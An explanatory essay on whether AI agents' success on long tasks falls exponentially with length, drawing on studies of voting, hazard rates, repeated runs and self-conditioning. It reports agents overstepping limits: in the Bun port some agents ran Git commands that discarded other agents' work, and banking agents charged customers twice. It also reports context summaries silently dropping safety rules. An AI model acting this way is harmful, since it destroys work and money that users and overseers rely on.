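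For each move, the system samples answers until one is ahead of every other by m votes (k in the paper). Suppose each sample is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong samples agree. Swapping right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer m ahead gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly m more votes than the loser, so the swapped sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^m times as likely as the original. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))^m to 1.

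At p = 0.99, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1. A lead of three votes raises the odds to about 970,000 to 1 (99³), or about one error per million steps. A lead of four raises them to about 96 million to 1 (99⁴). The table applies these odds to the twenty-disk puzzle.

| Lead required | Chance that a wrong move wins | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
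|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | effectively 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | effectively 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Requiring a lead of one more vote lets the system handle a task about 99 times longer at the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s, much as in von Neumann's circuits. The votes on one move can run in parallel, so the time taken grows only in proportion to s.

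It matters that each call makes only one move, because two samples count as agreeing only if they match exactly, and long sequences of moves seldom do. By the paper's cost formula, at 99% accuracy per move, the total cost would roughly double if each call made 100 moves and rise more than ten-thousandfold if each made 1,000.

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves. The rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, so a constant p is a good assumption for this puzzle. Small models made about as few errors as more expensive reasoning models, and the team chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini because it had by far the lowest expected cost among the commercial options. They calculated that they needed a lead of three for a 95% chance of a perfect run. By the formula above, that lead is enough if the model errs on fewer than about 0.37% of moves.

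The system also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, and sampled again. In the full run, about 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long answer, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, found three legal moves where the rules allow one, and kept repeating its reasoning until it hit the token limit.

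MAKER doesn't repair errors in the sense of the three-state model. Once a wrong move wins its vote, nothing undoes it, and the next call starts from the wrong position. Voting lowers q, the chance that an error enters the run. The paper's formula for the probability of a perfect run is still a per-step probability raised to the number of steps. The result is therefore consistent with pⁿ and shows how far voting over cheap repeated calls can raise p when a task suits it.

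### Where voting stops helping

Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. The designers knew the steps in advance and supplied the strategy, and each call needs only a few lines of information. A short program can also solve the puzzle without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which means working out a plan. The method also needs a task that can be split into steps small enough for a model to have a good chance of getting each one right, and they leave open whether some important tasks can't be split that way.

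A smaller experiment began to address the harder problem. Agents built on gpt-4.1-mini had to split multiplications into simpler parts themselves, and the system voted on the ways of splitting as well as on the answers. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. But there is a well-known way to split a multiplication into parts, and any two correct answers match exactly. Two good plans for an office reorganisation would probably not match, so the system would need another model to judge whether they agree, and that model could make errors too.

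Voting also depends on errors differing from sample to sample. Suppose a model is nearly always right, but on one move in 10,000 it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. These moves barely change its average error rate, but a lead-of-three vote picks the wrong answer on about 77% of them, which makes about 80 errors over a million moves. Requiring a lead of four raises the error rate on these moves to about 84%, because each extra vote is more likely to be for the wrong answer.

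The MAKER experiment came close to this problem once. Two separate tests of gpt-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 moves had no errors in common, which suggested that its errors were nearly independent. Yet in the full run, move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle on the right answer, far more than any other move. In the two wrong answers that the paper prints for this move, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2, and chose the same illegal move. Across the whole run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce, and discarding overlong and badly formatted answers removed part of the excess. The paper suggests rewording the prompt between samples, or using different models, to make shared errors rarer.

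Repair and voting help more with some irreversible actions than others. An agent can vote on a payment before sending it, because the samples are only proposals. But if the invoice has the wrong account number, every sample will have the wrong account. And with some actions, the agent can find out whether it was right only after acting, when it is too late to vote.

Attempts at repair can also cause damage. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation is lost, it can't tell whether the payment went through, and retrying may pay the bill twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every request carried an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat. Ordinary software can resend the same request, but an agent writes it afresh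 each time, so an identifier computed from its wording may not match. In the three-state model, careless retries move runs from contaminated to failed, which raises b.

### Porting Bun

A better comparison for a long task with real consequences is the port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, did this in 11 days, mostly with AI agents. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and he estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. His account is not independent, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model before its release.

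Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tested the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. At its peak, the system ran 64 agents at once, which wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first. Later rounds of agents fixed the errors that the Rust compiler reported, got individual commands running, and then worked through Bun's test suite. A few days in, a high share of the tests passed. By the end, the agents had made 6,502 commits, or saved sets of changes. Even if each commit had an independent 99.9% chance of being faultless, the chance that all of them were would have been about 0.15%. The project didn't need every commit to be faultless, because later commits could fix earlier ones.

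Several checks caught different errors. The compiler rejected code that broke Rust's rules. The tests, which make about a million checks, compared the new program's behaviour with what Bun is supposed to do. They were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old version and the new one. Two other agents also reviewed each change before it was committed. They were told to assume the change was wrong, and they saw only the change, not the author's reasoning. In one case the code compiled cleanly but would have released memory that another library was still using and would then have released again. A reviewer spotted this before the merge.

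Separating the reviewer from the author addresses the weakness in Razied's chess test, where the model judged its move using the same faulty picture of the board. Wang and colleagues observe that checkers often share the worker's information, which limits what they can find. Bun's reviewers were instances of the same model, so they could still share its blind spots, unlike the compiler and the tests.

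The early trouble came from actions that were hard to reverse. About two minutes after the agents started on all the files, some of them ran commands in Git, the system that tracks versions of code. These commands set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, including those of other agents. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code. In the three-state model, these changes lowered b. Most other mistakes were easy to undo, since Git keeps earlier versions and the old Bun stayed in use throughout.

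Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days, read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong, so the repair rate partly reflects his work. This is also a single success, and nobody knows how many similar attempts have failed. The project did produce working software. According to Sumner, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found traces of an unreleased Bun version in his copy that support this.

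A port also has an unusual advantage, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Someone building a new product has to decide what counts as correct and write the tests. If an agent misunderstands the product and writes both the code and the tests, the code can pass every test and still be wrong.

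## The reply that steps are neither equal nor independent

A project can fail because of one misunderstanding of what the product is for, even if nearly every other step went well. The exponential model can't represent this because it gives every step the same chance of success. Some critics object that risk is concentrated in certain tasks or steps, so an agent's average success rate per step doesn't determine its success rate on a long task.

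### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Suppose an agent faces easy and hard tasks in equal numbers. It gets 99.9% of steps right on easy tasks and 90% on hard ones, an average of 94.95%. The formula, applied to this average, predicts that the agent finishes a 100-step task 0.9495¹⁰⁰ = 0.6% of the time. In fact it finishes 90% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, so it succeeds 45% of the time.

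| Steps in the task | Prediction from the average step | Actual success | Chance that a run still on course fails at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 35% | 55% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 7.5% | 48% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 45% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 18% | 0.10% |

The chance of failing falls from 5% at the first step to 0.1% by step 100, although the agent never gets better. Runs on hard tasks fail early, so they make up only 11% of surviving runs after 20 steps and about 0.5% after 50.

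This only works if the hard steps are concentrated in some tasks and rare in others. If every 100-step task contained 50 easy steps and 50 hard ones, the agent would succeed only 0.5% of the time.

Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) gives the general result. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time, such as books in print, to last longer still. Ord shows that it can appear without survivors growing more robust, which is how people often explain it, as long as different things have different constant hazard rates. The fragile ones fail first, so the hazard rate of the remaining group falls. Radioactive isotopes as a group show the effect, though no single isotope does. According to *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020), Proschan introduced the idea in 1963.

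Ord's main example spreads the hazard rates evenly between zero and some maximum K. Averaging the exponential curves gives a probability of surviving n steps of (1 − exp(−Kn))/(Kn), which for long tasks is close to 1/(Kn). Doubling the length of a long task then roughly halves the success rate, whereas under a single exponential the success rate would be squared. If K is 10% per step, about 10% of 100-step tasks and 5% of 200-step tasks succeed. An agent with the same average error rate, but a constant 5% at every step, would complete 0.6% and 0.004%.

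The slow decline lasts only if some tasks have hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero. If every task has at least some minimum rate, the curve eventually becomes an exponential at that rate. In the example with two kinds of task, this has happened by about step 50, after which success falls by 0.1% per step, the error rate on easy tasks.

Ord raises this problem in a footnote to *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the hazard rate could be constant within each task and still seem to fall across the whole set. He suggests a similar explanation for human results. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant hazard rate would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, or the data may combine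 people of different ability.

### A chain of programming requests

A coding benchmark shows how misleading it can be to reason from the average step. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase. Each step is a whole request with a budget of two to four hours, such as moving an interpreter to the next version of the Lua language. The agent starts each step from the code it left after the previous one.

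The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps. If steps were equal and independent, it would complete about 1% of chains of average length (8.3 steps) and 5.9% of the shortest chains. It actually completed 18.5% of its chains. The share of its runs with no failed step fell from 55% in the first fifth of the chain to 19% in the last. This implies a success rate of very roughly 85% per step for runs that have not yet failed, far above the 56.8% average, which includes steps taken after a failure.

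Across all nine models, a step passed 70.2% of the time if the previous step had passed and 14.1% of the time if it had failed. Differences in difficulty between chains would produce this gap, and so would pooling the models, the weakest of which passed only 13.9% of its steps. But a failed step may also leave behind code that makes the next one harder. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to start each step from a correct solution to the earlier ones. Zeng and colleagues list that experiment as future work.

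### A few tokens that matter

Arbuzov and colleagues apply the objection to the tokens within a single text. They argue that most tokens are easy to predict from the words around them, and that a small share of "key" tokens carries most of the risk. Key tokens include factual claims, logical operators, references back to something mentioned earlier and changes of topic. If an output has n tokens, m of them key, the chance that it is correct is approximately

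(1 − e₁)^m × (1 − e₂)^(n − m)

where e₁ is the error rate on key tokens and e₂ the much lower rate on the rest. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that e₂ approaches zero as the text gets longer, because the model has more context to go on. How success depends on length then comes down to how fast m grows, and they describe three possibilities:

- If m grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n, much more slowly than an exponential.
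- If m grows with a fractional power of n, such as its square root, success follows a "stretched" exponential, which declines more and more slowly.
- If m stops growing at some maximum, success stops falling too. Even a book-length argument, on this view, depends on a limited number of critical decisions.

The table compares these with a fourth case, in which key tokens are a constant share of the text. It assumes a 1% error rate on key tokens, no errors on the others, and nine key tokens in the first 100.

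| Tokens in the output | m is always 9% of n | m grows with √n | m grows with log n | m stops at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 75% | 87% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 40% | 83% | 82% |
| 100,000 | effectively 0 | 6% | 80% | 82% |

The column where m is always 9% of n is an ordinary exponential, with an error rate about one-eleventh of what it would be if every token were key. The scarcity of key tokens therefore refutes LeCun's formula only if their share of the text shrinks as the text grows.

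Arbuzov and colleagues' best evidence is about the size of that share. They cite a study by Fang and colleagues in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. A language model's accuracy on those tokens closely tracked its performance on other tasks, while its accuracy on the remaining 91% barely did. This supports the idea that some tokens matter more, but it doesn't show that m grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues describe the share as "small and stable", which would make their own model exponential.

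For the case in which m stops growing, they rely on a system that compressed its context by 99% and lost less than 1.5% in accuracy, which they say requires m to be effectively bounded. But removing 99% of a longer text leaves more behind, so the result is also compatible with m being a constant share of the text. The result also concerns text that a model reads, while LeCun's argument is about errors in text that it writes.

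Non-key tokens could matter as well. If their error rate, e₂, stayed at 0.01% instead of approaching zero, a 10,000-token output with only 20 key tokens would be entirely correct about 30% of the time rather than 82%.

Arbuzov and colleagues call their framework a synthesis rather than a derivation. Nobody has yet measured m, e₁ and e₂ together on one benchmark, so the three growth patterns are hypotheses, not fitted curves. They also argue that errors cluster, because a model that gets a key token wrong then writes fluent text consistent with the mistake. As in the earlier example, this clustering doesn't change the chance of a run with no mistakes.

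The same reasoning applies to an agent's actions. In the office task, two of the agent's 98 actions caused the failure. The earlier example of an agent with five irreversible actions in every run matches the case where m stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues leave the link between tokens and reasoning steps to future work.

### Subtasks an agent can't do

Oliver Sourbut's *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* (2026) interprets the hazard rate differently, as the fraction of possible subtasks that an agent can't do. In this model, each task draws subtasks at random from a large pool. Tasks that take people longer draw more of them, so human time is a rough proxy for the number of subtasks. For the most part, an agent succeeds at a subtask if it has the necessary knowledge and skill or can work it out, and otherwise fails.

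If the agent can't do 2% of the subtasks in the pool, a task with 50 subtasks has a 0.98⁵⁰ = 36% chance of containing none of them, so the agent completes 36% of such tasks. The pⁿ model gives the same success rate for an agent that fails at random on 2% of subtasks, and the two rates match at every task length. METR's fitted curve predicts success from task length alone, so it can't be used to distinguish the two agents.

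The two agents differ when they try the same task again. An agent that makes errors at random has a 36% chance of completing each 50-subtask task on each attempt. Over eight attempts, it would succeed at least once and fail at least once on about 97% of these tasks. Sourbut's agent would succeed every time on 36% of them and fail every time on the other 64%.

The difference also matters when deciding whether to retry. Four attempts would raise the first agent's chance of at least one success from 36% to 84%. More attempts would not help Sourbut's agent, which would need new abilities. Sourbut's best guess is that these come mainly from training on more relevant examples.

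A commenter on the post proposed checking whether agents' pass rates on individual tasks are all zero or one. The commenter thought that agents occasionally pass some of the hard tasks. Sourbut agreed that some subtasks are at the edge of an agent's ability and said he hadn't looked at METR's results task by task. Another commenter pointed out that pass rates would also bunch near zero and one if success depended steeply on the gap between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. Bunching therefore doesn't prove that any subtask is strictly impossible.

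### Trying the same task again

METR's repeated runs could settle much of this. Each model typically attempts each of about 230 tasks eight times, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). As already noted, GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. These tasks take people a similar time, so length can't explain much of why GPT-5 always passed some and always failed others.

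Two other benchmarks report enough data to repeat the comparison with newer models. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find and repair security flaws that the researchers inserted into real software, with four attempts at each of 250 tasks. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave agents eight attempts at each of 25 simulated banking tasks, with no further instructions during an attempt. The last column of the table shows how many tasks would have mixed results if every task were equally hard for the model.

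| Benchmark and model | Single attempts that pass | Tasks passed every time | Mixed results | Tasks failed every time | Mixed results expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-bench, GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 55% | 18% | 27% | 81% |
| CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 53% | 26% | 21% | 79% |
| CWE-bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58% | 37% | 37% | 26% | 86% |
| Bank-World, GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 32% | 48% | 20% | 99% |
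| Bank-World, Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 24% | 44% | 32% | 99% |
| Bank-World, Grok 4.7 | 34% | 4% | 76% | 20% | 96% |
| Bank-World, Gemini 4 Argon | 39% | 0% | 76% | 24% | 98% |

Every model has fewer mixed results than it would if all tasks were equally hard, and the gap is large on CWE-bench. This is strong evidence that difficulty differs between tasks. But the results don't fit a strict version of Sourbut's theory either. Gemini 4 Argon had mixed results on 19 of the 25 banking tasks and failed the other six every time.

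The number of attempts affects these figures. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task on each attempt has a 66% chance of passing all four of four attempts and a 43% chance of passing all eight of eight, so the Bank-World figures would show more mixed results even if the models behaved identically on both benchmarks. On CWE-bench, an attempt also counted as a failure if the model's provider refused the request, for example through a safety filter. A model may therefore have failed some tasks on every attempt because of refusals rather than a lack of skill.

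A third benchmark, *ScienceIDE* (2026), also found large differences between models. Overall, 28% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three valid attempts. GPT-6 Astra had such mixed results on 8 of 85 tasks, and Gemini on 33. Whether results are all-or-nothing seems to depend as much on the model as on the tasks.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports tests of a small coding agent that failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Most of these 83 tasks were close to impossible for it. Eight failures alone don't show this, because an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. But when the researchers ran modified versions of the agent on the 83 tasks, only 10 of 664 runs succeeded, or 1.5%. A 10% chance on each task would have produced about 66 successes.

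An agent can also fail consistently because slips accumulate. In the earlier example, the agent had a 90% success rate on each step of a hard task, so no single step was beyond it, but over 100 steps it would still fail practically every time. To tell whether an agent lacks an ability or is failing through accumulated slips, researchers have to look at where the failures happen.

Some failures on Rupawalla's banking tasks look like missing abilities. In one task, agents had to divide $40,000 among the recipients of a partner distribution. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got the split right in all eight attempts. Gemini got it wrong in all eight and Grok in seven. All fifteen wrong answers had the same payments, consistent with leaving out a $275 sum owed to the partnership. Random slips would rarely produce the same wrong figures fifteen times. Voting among Gemini's attempts would not have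 helped, because they all agreed.

Other failures were less consistent. In a task about returned payments, Grok charged a customer twice for the same fees in all eight attempts, Gemini and Sol in seven each, and Opus in five. Opus completed the whole task correctly twice and Sol once. Those two could do the work but usually didn't, which fits Sourbut's point about subtasks at the edge of an agent's ability.

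METR's own summary of its 2025 results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, instead suggests that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills for single steps. The banking results give some support to both views. Agents reached the right main decision in 574 single-turn attempts but didn't complete the required actions in 173 of them.

### Do long tasks contain more hard steps?

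Unequal steps change the shape of the curve only if long tasks have fewer hard steps per hour of work than short ones, or if hard steps are concentrated in particular tasks. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, or if every subtask is drawn at random from the same pool, the chance of meeting a fatal one grows steadily with length and success still falls exponentially.

Long tasks might present fewer new difficulties for their length, partly because they repeat work. Sourbut notes that they may include more repeated work and more alternative routes to the goal. Doubling the number of files in the port of Bun would probably not have doubled the kinds of problem, because Sumner had worked out the main translation patterns at the start. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* discusses a similar argument, that difficulty differs much more between short tasks than between long ones,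 so moving from a one-month task to a two-month task might add little that is new.

METR's way of counting removes some of this advantage. It treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task, so its long tasks exclude much of the repetitive work that would make them easier. Sourbut acknowledges that long tasks could also be harder than the simple picture suggests, because they may require skills that short ones hardly test, such as making a plan and adapting it as things change.

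The relation between length and difficulty also varies by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded benchmarks on which, for most models, doubling the human time raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. On those benchmarks, time was too weak a guide to difficulty for a time horizon to mean much. An agent's success on them depends mostly on the particular task rather than its length, so pⁿ, with n counted in human minutes, would describe it poorly.

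Ord concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that METR's data show hazard rates falling with task length, as a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce. But a declining rate has other possible causes. Sourbut suggests that some difficulties, such as understanding the instructions, may come once per task whatever its length. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions 10% of the time and then has a constant 1% error rate per step. Its average failure rate is 2.0% per step on a 10-step task and 1.1% on a 100-step task, although the steps are no easier in the longer task.

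Researchers could test the critics' claim directly by splitting tasks of different lengths into subtasks and starting the agent on each subtask from a correct state. If the agent failed equally often per subtask in two-hour and twenty-hour tasks, and the hard subtasks were spread evenly among the tasks, success would still fall exponentially with task length, even if some subtasks were far harder than others.

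## The view that long runs do worse than multiplication predicts

An agent might instead fail more often per subtask on a twenty-hour task than on a two-hour one. A value of p measured on short tasks would then be too high for long ones, and pⁿ would overestimate their success rate. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01% at step 1, 0.02% at step 2 and so on. About 60% of runs would complete 100 steps. If a constant hazard rate had produced the same 60%, 36% of runs would complete 200 steps and 13% would complete 400. With the rising rate, 13% complete 200 steps and 0.03% complete 400.

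### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured p on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model reads a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total.

The team tested models of several sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families on the task, telling them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting 15 turns right in a row. If its p were constant, it would have to make an error on at least 4.5% of turns, which doesn't fit its near-perfect accuracy on the first turn.

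Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the conversation went on. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. The difficulty seems to be keeping a total up to date while also looking up numbers.

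### Planting wrong answers

The model might do worse late in a conversation because of the length itself, or because its own earlier mistakes lead it to make more. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, chose what share of them to make wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when every earlier answer was correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

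Larger models handled length better but not the planted mistakes. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still lost accuracy as the share of wrong answers rose.

Only the damage from length bears directly on pⁿ, because pⁿ is the probability of a run with no mistakes, and such a run has no mistakes to copy. In the experiment, the hazard rate rises with length for the smaller models but hardly rises over 100 turns for the largest ones. Models that handled 100 turns well lost accuracy when the researchers added more turns, but by then they were also reading their own mistakes.

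### What reasoning models changed

The Qwen3 models also have a mode, trained through reinforcement learning, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because the training rewards getting the task right rather than continuing the text plausibly, and because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons from scratch each time. The written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

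Cheaper remedies did less:

- Asking the Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.
- Asking models to recheck the previous total helped Gemma3 at first. But the extra text filled the context window, the limit on how much a model can read at once, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.
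- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped more. That works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs, which is rarely true of a software project.
- Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn barely helped.

The weak result for voting contrasts with MAKER's million moves without an error. Each call in MAKER received only the current position and the previous move, whereas the voters in the running-total task all received the same conversation, including any mistakes in it. They may therefore have tended to make mistakes on the same steps.

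The team also asked leading reasoning models of 2025 to add up long lists of numbers in a single reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it was about 1 in 10,000 per number.

Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that self-conditioning resembled what happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world). Typically, an agent kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. The researchers caution that deciding which steps in such runs are wrong is a matter of judgement. An agent might also repeat an action because it doesn't know what else to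 do.

### One unusual tool call after another

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for self-reinforcing errors in more realistic tasks. Lee used data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Runs averaged about 20 turns. In 515 cases, or 22.5%, the same model succeeded in some runs of a task and failed in others. Comparing the runs within each case holds the model and the task fixed.

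For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number of different tools in the run and the list combined. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model. After a call to a tool that wasn't on the list, the chance that the next call was also off the list rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1% to about 41%.

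Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually and that each deviation makes the next more likely. But an effect of this size would fade quickly if each call depended only on the one before it. An unusual call would raise the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points at the next call, about 5 points at the call after that and about 1 point at the third. The share of unusual calls would settle at about 23% within a few calls, so this clustering would not make an agent steadily worse over a 20-turn run.

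An unusual call isn't necessarily a mistake either. An agent might reach the right answer by a less common route that takes several calls to the same tool.

Lee infers that the drift is gradual because successful and failed runs had similar adherence in the first half. The difference was barely significant at the three-quarter mark and clear only at the end. The measure may produce some of this pattern, because early in a run no agent has had time to use most of the tools on the list. Lee's worked example looks more like a single mistake than gradual drift. One model had to create a milestone on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its successful run took six steps. A failed run began with the same five steps, chose a different tool at the sixth, and made 32 more unusual calls without writing the file it needed.

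Lee found that adherence mattered less on longer tasks, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). If drift were the main reason long tasks are hard, adherence should matter most on them. Lee's explanation is that longer tasks give an agent more chances to get back on course, which supports the case for repair.

Lee estimates that restarting the least adherent third of runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this from past runs, assuming that a restarted run would follow the list as closely as the successful runs did. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run might cause both high adherence and success.

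### Businesses that melt down

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) allows much longer runs. An agent manages a simulated vending machine, and although each decision is simple, a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered.

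Wang and colleagues list misread delivery schedules and forgotten orders among the triggers. Their own study of other failed runs suggests why agents struggle to escape loops. An agent that noticed a loop typically changed its next action but kept the false belief that caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

The meltdowns showed no clear correlation with the context window filling up. This counts against the simplest explanation for a falling p, that the agent runs out of room to remember things. The hazard rate could still have changed, because other things also change as a run gets longer.

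The meltdowns come from models available in early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents derail. *AutoVend* (2026) lists two later versions of the benchmark from Andon Labs. Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and the Arena version has several agents compete, each with one machine.

Running a business also differs from most benchmark tasks because, as *AutoVend* points out, a decision affects stock and cash long after the agent makes it. This delay alone can make long runs do worse than short ones suggest. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each day of making a serious mistake that it never notices, such as forgetting an order. From the next day on, the mistake has a 10% chance per day of ruining the business. The table compares the share of businesses still running with a forecast that compounds the survival rate from the first ten days.

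| Days | Businesses still running | Forecast from the first 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 93% |
| 30 | 67% | 82% |
| 100 | 17% | 51% |
| 365 | 0.08% | 8% |

The agent is no worse at its job on day 100 than on day 1, but a ten-day test overestimates how long the businesses will survive because it ends before most mistakes have had their effect. Once mistakes have had time to take effect, the businesses fail at a nearly constant 2% a day, so the survival curve becomes exponential again. Recording forgotten orders as well as bankruptcies would improve the forecast.

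### Fine or derailed

Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In their reading, the evidence suggests that a run either goes fine or derails badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict what will derail it.

But pⁿ also predicts two outcomes for individual runs. With a constant hazard rate and no repair, each run is fine until it fails. The smooth curve describes the share of runs that are still fine, just as radioactive decay is smooth although each atom either has decayed or hasn't. To challenge the formula, researchers would have to show that the share of derailed runs grows faster or slower than a constant hazard rate implies, and they can't show that from a split between profitable and ruined businesses at one run length.

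Chen and colleagues also cite two findings as evidence that agents do worse than independent errors predict:

- In a study called *Strained Coherence*, coding agents showed measurable signs of strain before they failed. This means that the hazard rate differs between strained and unstrained runs. If runs become strained as they go on, the hazard rate rises, as it does in the vending example. If some runs are strained from the start because their tasks are hard, those runs fail early and the hazard rate of the rest falls.
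- TRAJEVAL, a tool for analysing coding runs, showed that capable models often found the right code and then failed to fix it. That concentrates the risk in one stage. If each task has only one such stage, a longer search for the code adds little risk.

Their survey contains a clearer reason to expect trouble in long runs. When a run's text outgrows the context window, the software often compresses it into a summary. According to *Governance Decay*, another study they cite, this can silently delete safety rules the agent received at the start, because a rule that hasn't come up yet looks irrelevant to the task. A run short enough to need no summary can't fail this way, so a p measured on short runs leaves out the risk. The damage depends on the software around the model, and a developer could reduce it by adding the rules back after each summary.

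### When correlated errors help and when they hurt

Researchers disagree about what correlated errors mean for long tasks. Arbuzov and colleagues cite the clustering of errors as part of their case against exponential decline, whereas Chen and colleagues associate correlated errors with worse performance than independence predicts. The disagreement mostly disappears once we specify which errors are correlated and whether the agent can repair them.

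As in the earlier examples, errors that cluster after a fatal first mistake don't change the chance of success, but they do raise the average error rate. Suppose an agent errs on 5% of steps until its first mistake and on 50% afterwards. It has a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake (0.95²⁰), but on average it errs on about 21% of the steps.

Putting the average error rate of 21% into the formula gives a success rate below 1%, so someone who saw the agent succeed 36% of the time might conclude that clustering had helped. In one sense it has. Of two agents with the same average error rate, the one whose errors cluster has more clean runs, though this is because it makes its first mistake less often.

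Clustering does harm when the agent can repair its mistakes, because an error that leads to another slows the repair. Self-conditioning matters most in this case. In the earlier table for the three-state model, lowering the repair rate from 50% to 10% per step cut the share of runs that survive 100 steps from 77% to 44%.

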